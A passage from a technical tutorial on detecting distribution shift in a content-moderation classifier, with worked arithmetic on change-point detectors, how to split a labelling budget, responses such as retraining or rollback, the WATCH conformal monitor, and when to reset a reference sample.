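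Other methods identify the features responsible. In *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability*, Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) project the data onto many random lines, compare old and new values along each, and use the lines to work out which features contribute most to the change. Their detector raised at least 48% fewer false alarms on average than common alternatives, although its threshold does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate. Knowing the feature helps the operator if it is something like "age" or "account type", but not if it is the 412th number in an embedding.

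Feature attributions can show whether a change affects what the classifier relies on. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* also uses them to explain a second model that predicts the classifier's uncertainty. Attributions could help when a familiar feature starts to influence predictions differently, but they may not help with coded slang, because a classifier that never learned the slang will probably give it almost no weight, however common it becomes.

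### Splitting 200 labels

The operator can now use a filter to pick out coded posts and count them. Suppose the filter is accurate and reviewers can label 200 posts. If they label 100 coded posts and 100 posts drawn at random from all traffic, they should find about 60 errors in the coded sample and nine in the random one. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 34%, about four times the true rate, because coded posts make up more than half of the labelled posts but only 10% of traffic.

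The correct estimate weights each group by its share of traffic:

0.10 × (error rate on coded posts) + 0.90 × (error rate on other posts)

With error rates of 60% for coded posts and 3% for other posts, this gives an overall error rate of 8.7%. The 3% comes from the random sample. Without that sample, the operator would know only that coded posts add six percentage points, and would not detect any other kind of post on which the classifier had become worse. The random sample also covers coded posts that the filter misses, as long as the operator counts them among the other posts.

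The table shows the standard error of each estimate, in percentage points, for four ways to split the labels. Coded posts in the random sample count towards the rate for coded posts.

| Labels on coded posts | Labels on random posts | Error rate on coded posts | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 3.5 | No estimate |
| 100 | 100 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 150 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 200 | 11.0 | 1.6 |

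The split of 50 and 150 gives a slightly better estimate of the overall error rate than the others. Labelling more coded posts mainly shows how badly the classifier handles them and provides examples for retraining. None of the splits is enough to establish whether the error rate exceeds the platform's 6% limit, because the estimate of 8.7% is less than two standard errors above it. The operator has good reason to prepare a response, and labelling randomly chosen posts for another day or two would make the evidence much stronger.

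### Comparing the responses

The table shows six responses applied to the platform's 10,000 posts a day, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and that retraining cuts the error rate on coded posts from 60% to 20%.

| Response | Result per day | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 870 errors | Labels show that errors are within the limit |
| Send 100 coded posts to reviewers | 810 errors | Few posts are affected, or each error is costly |
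| Abstain on all coded posts | 270 errors, 1,000 posts undecided | Waiting does little harm |
| Reweight old data | 870 errors until somebody changes the classifier or its cut-off | The mix has changed but the right answers have not |
| Retrain | 470 errors | The change will last and new labels are available |
| Roll back | 870 errors if the old version has the same weakness | A release caused the problem |

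Sending 100 coded posts a day to reviewers would use up all their capacity and end the random sampling that measures the overall error rate. If the classifier abstains instead, the platform must still either show or hide the post while it waits for a decision. The operator would also have to use the slang filter to choose which posts to abstain on, since abstaining when confidence is low would miss the coded posts that the classifier passes with high confidence.

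Rolling back is quick and easy to reverse, so it is a good first step if the change began minutes after a release. If the classifier did not change, an older version would probably make the same mistakes. After a policy change, an older version would be no better, and reweighting the old data would not help because its labels follow the old rules.

Retraining is the only response in the table that decides every post and brings the error rate below 6%. The operator should keep some labelled posts of both kinds out of training to test the new classifier. If its error rate on routine posts rose from 3% to 4%, it would make 90 more errors a day, which would cancel almost a quarter of the benefit of retraining.

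### A monitor that adapts first

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this decision. Its monitor adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm when adapting is not enough. The paper's example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection. A modest rise in young adult patients is a mild shift, because the model already has plenty of data on them. The model needs attention if patients are much older than any in its training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

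The method builds on the conformal test martingales described earlier, in which a bettor's wealth grows if new queries look unusual. Here the strangeness score measures how far the prediction is from the right answer, so the monitor needs true labels. It works in four steps:

1. Compare each new score with the scores of earlier labelled examples, and bet against the assumption that nothing has changed.
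2. Run another martingale on the inputs alone. When it detects a shift, freeze the set of earlier examples and begin to adapt.
3. Use a domain classifier to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic.
4. Keep betting, but against the weighted scores. Raise an alarm if the wealth passes a threshold.

Together, the two martingales suggest a cause.

| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale | Likely cause |
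|---|---|---|
| Detects a shift | No alarm | Covariate shift that weighting can handle |
| Detects a shift | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for weighting |
| Detects no shift | Alarm | Concept shift |

If the inputs and the right answers change together, both martingales can react, and the operator could mistake the result for an extreme covariate shift.

Prinster and colleagues tested the monitor on photographs that they had artificially brightened. When they slightly brightened fewer than half of the images, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm but the weighted one did not. When they strongly brightened 70% of the images, both did. On three datasets with concept shift, the weighted martingale needed 116 to 190 labelled observations on average to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, with both methods limited to a 1% chance of ever raising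 a false alarm. Versions that control the average run length instead were closer in speed, and on one dataset they were about equally fast.

The false-alarm guarantee requires correct weights, so an alarm can also mean that the program estimated them badly. Leong's reweighting failed for this reason on several safety classifiers. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their general theorem, which needs the additional assumption that new data do not depend on the order of past data. The correction does not affect the covariate-shift method.

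The bigger problem for the moderation platform is that a shift can be harmful even if it is easy to adapt to. If the weights are correct, the reweighted old posts have the same 8.7% error rate as the new traffic, so the bettor has nothing to win. The monitor would probably not raise an alarm about the slang, even though the error rate had passed the platform's limit.

The monitor does this because it is designed to keep sets of plausible answers reliable, and a set can stay reliable by including more answers. A platform that needs one answer per post should check its overall error rate whenever the input martingale detects a shift.

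### When to reset the reference sample

After a lasting change, a detector with a frozen reference sample will keep raising alarms. *Change Detection Algorithms* describes the usual solution for tracking a signal whose level occasionally jumps. The program estimates a baseline, checks for a change, and updates the baseline after each alarm, ideally using data from the estimated change time onwards. The threshold should be high enough that false alarms are not much more frequent than real jumps, because each false alarm leads to an unnecessary update.

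Taking a new reference sample after an alarm works well for tracking the current level, but a classifier's operator also needs to know whether that level is acceptable. If the platform takes the new sample after the slang has spread, 10% of the posts in it are coded, and the alarms stop even though the classifier still makes 870 errors a day.

The same can happen to a CUSUM on labelled errors. If the operator accepts 8.7% as the new baseline and designs the CUSUM to detect a doubling, each error adds 0.69 to the total and each correct answer subtracts 0.10. The total then drifts upwards only if the error rate exceeds 12.6%, more than twice the platform's limit.

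Updating the reference automatically at regular intervals can hide a slow change. If coded slang grows by 0.1 percentage points a day and the platform replaces its reference every week, the share never differs from the reference by more than about 0.7 points. With the kernel used earlier, the resulting MMD² is about a tenth of the random error for a window of 1,500 posts. Jacob and colleagues' detector has a similar weakness because it compares the two halves of a sliding window, so its reference is always recent data.

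However, a frozen reference can hide a failure too. Suppose harmless one-word thank-yous grow to 30% of traffic and stay there. If they differ from other posts as much as coded slang does, they produce an MMD² of 0.045, 14 times what the rise in slang produces. The detector would raise an alarm on every window, and the operator would soon ignore it. When the slang then spread, nobody would notice the small increase in MMD².

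The operator should reset the reference only after random labels show that the classifier works on the new traffic. After thank-yous spread, the error rate is 3.0%, so 200 random labels should reveal about six errors. Six errors would put the error rate below 6% with 95% confidence, which is enough to justify a reset. After slang spreads, the same number of labels would reveal about 17 errors, and the operator should repair the classifier first. Retraining changes the classifier's scores and embeddings, so any detector that uses them will need a new reference, but the old reference for the separate encoder remains usable.

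It also makes sense to keep the original reference sample and compare new traffic with it every few months, to reveal slow changes that several resets may have hidden. The limit on labelled errors should stay at 6% through every reset unless the platform decides to tolerate more.
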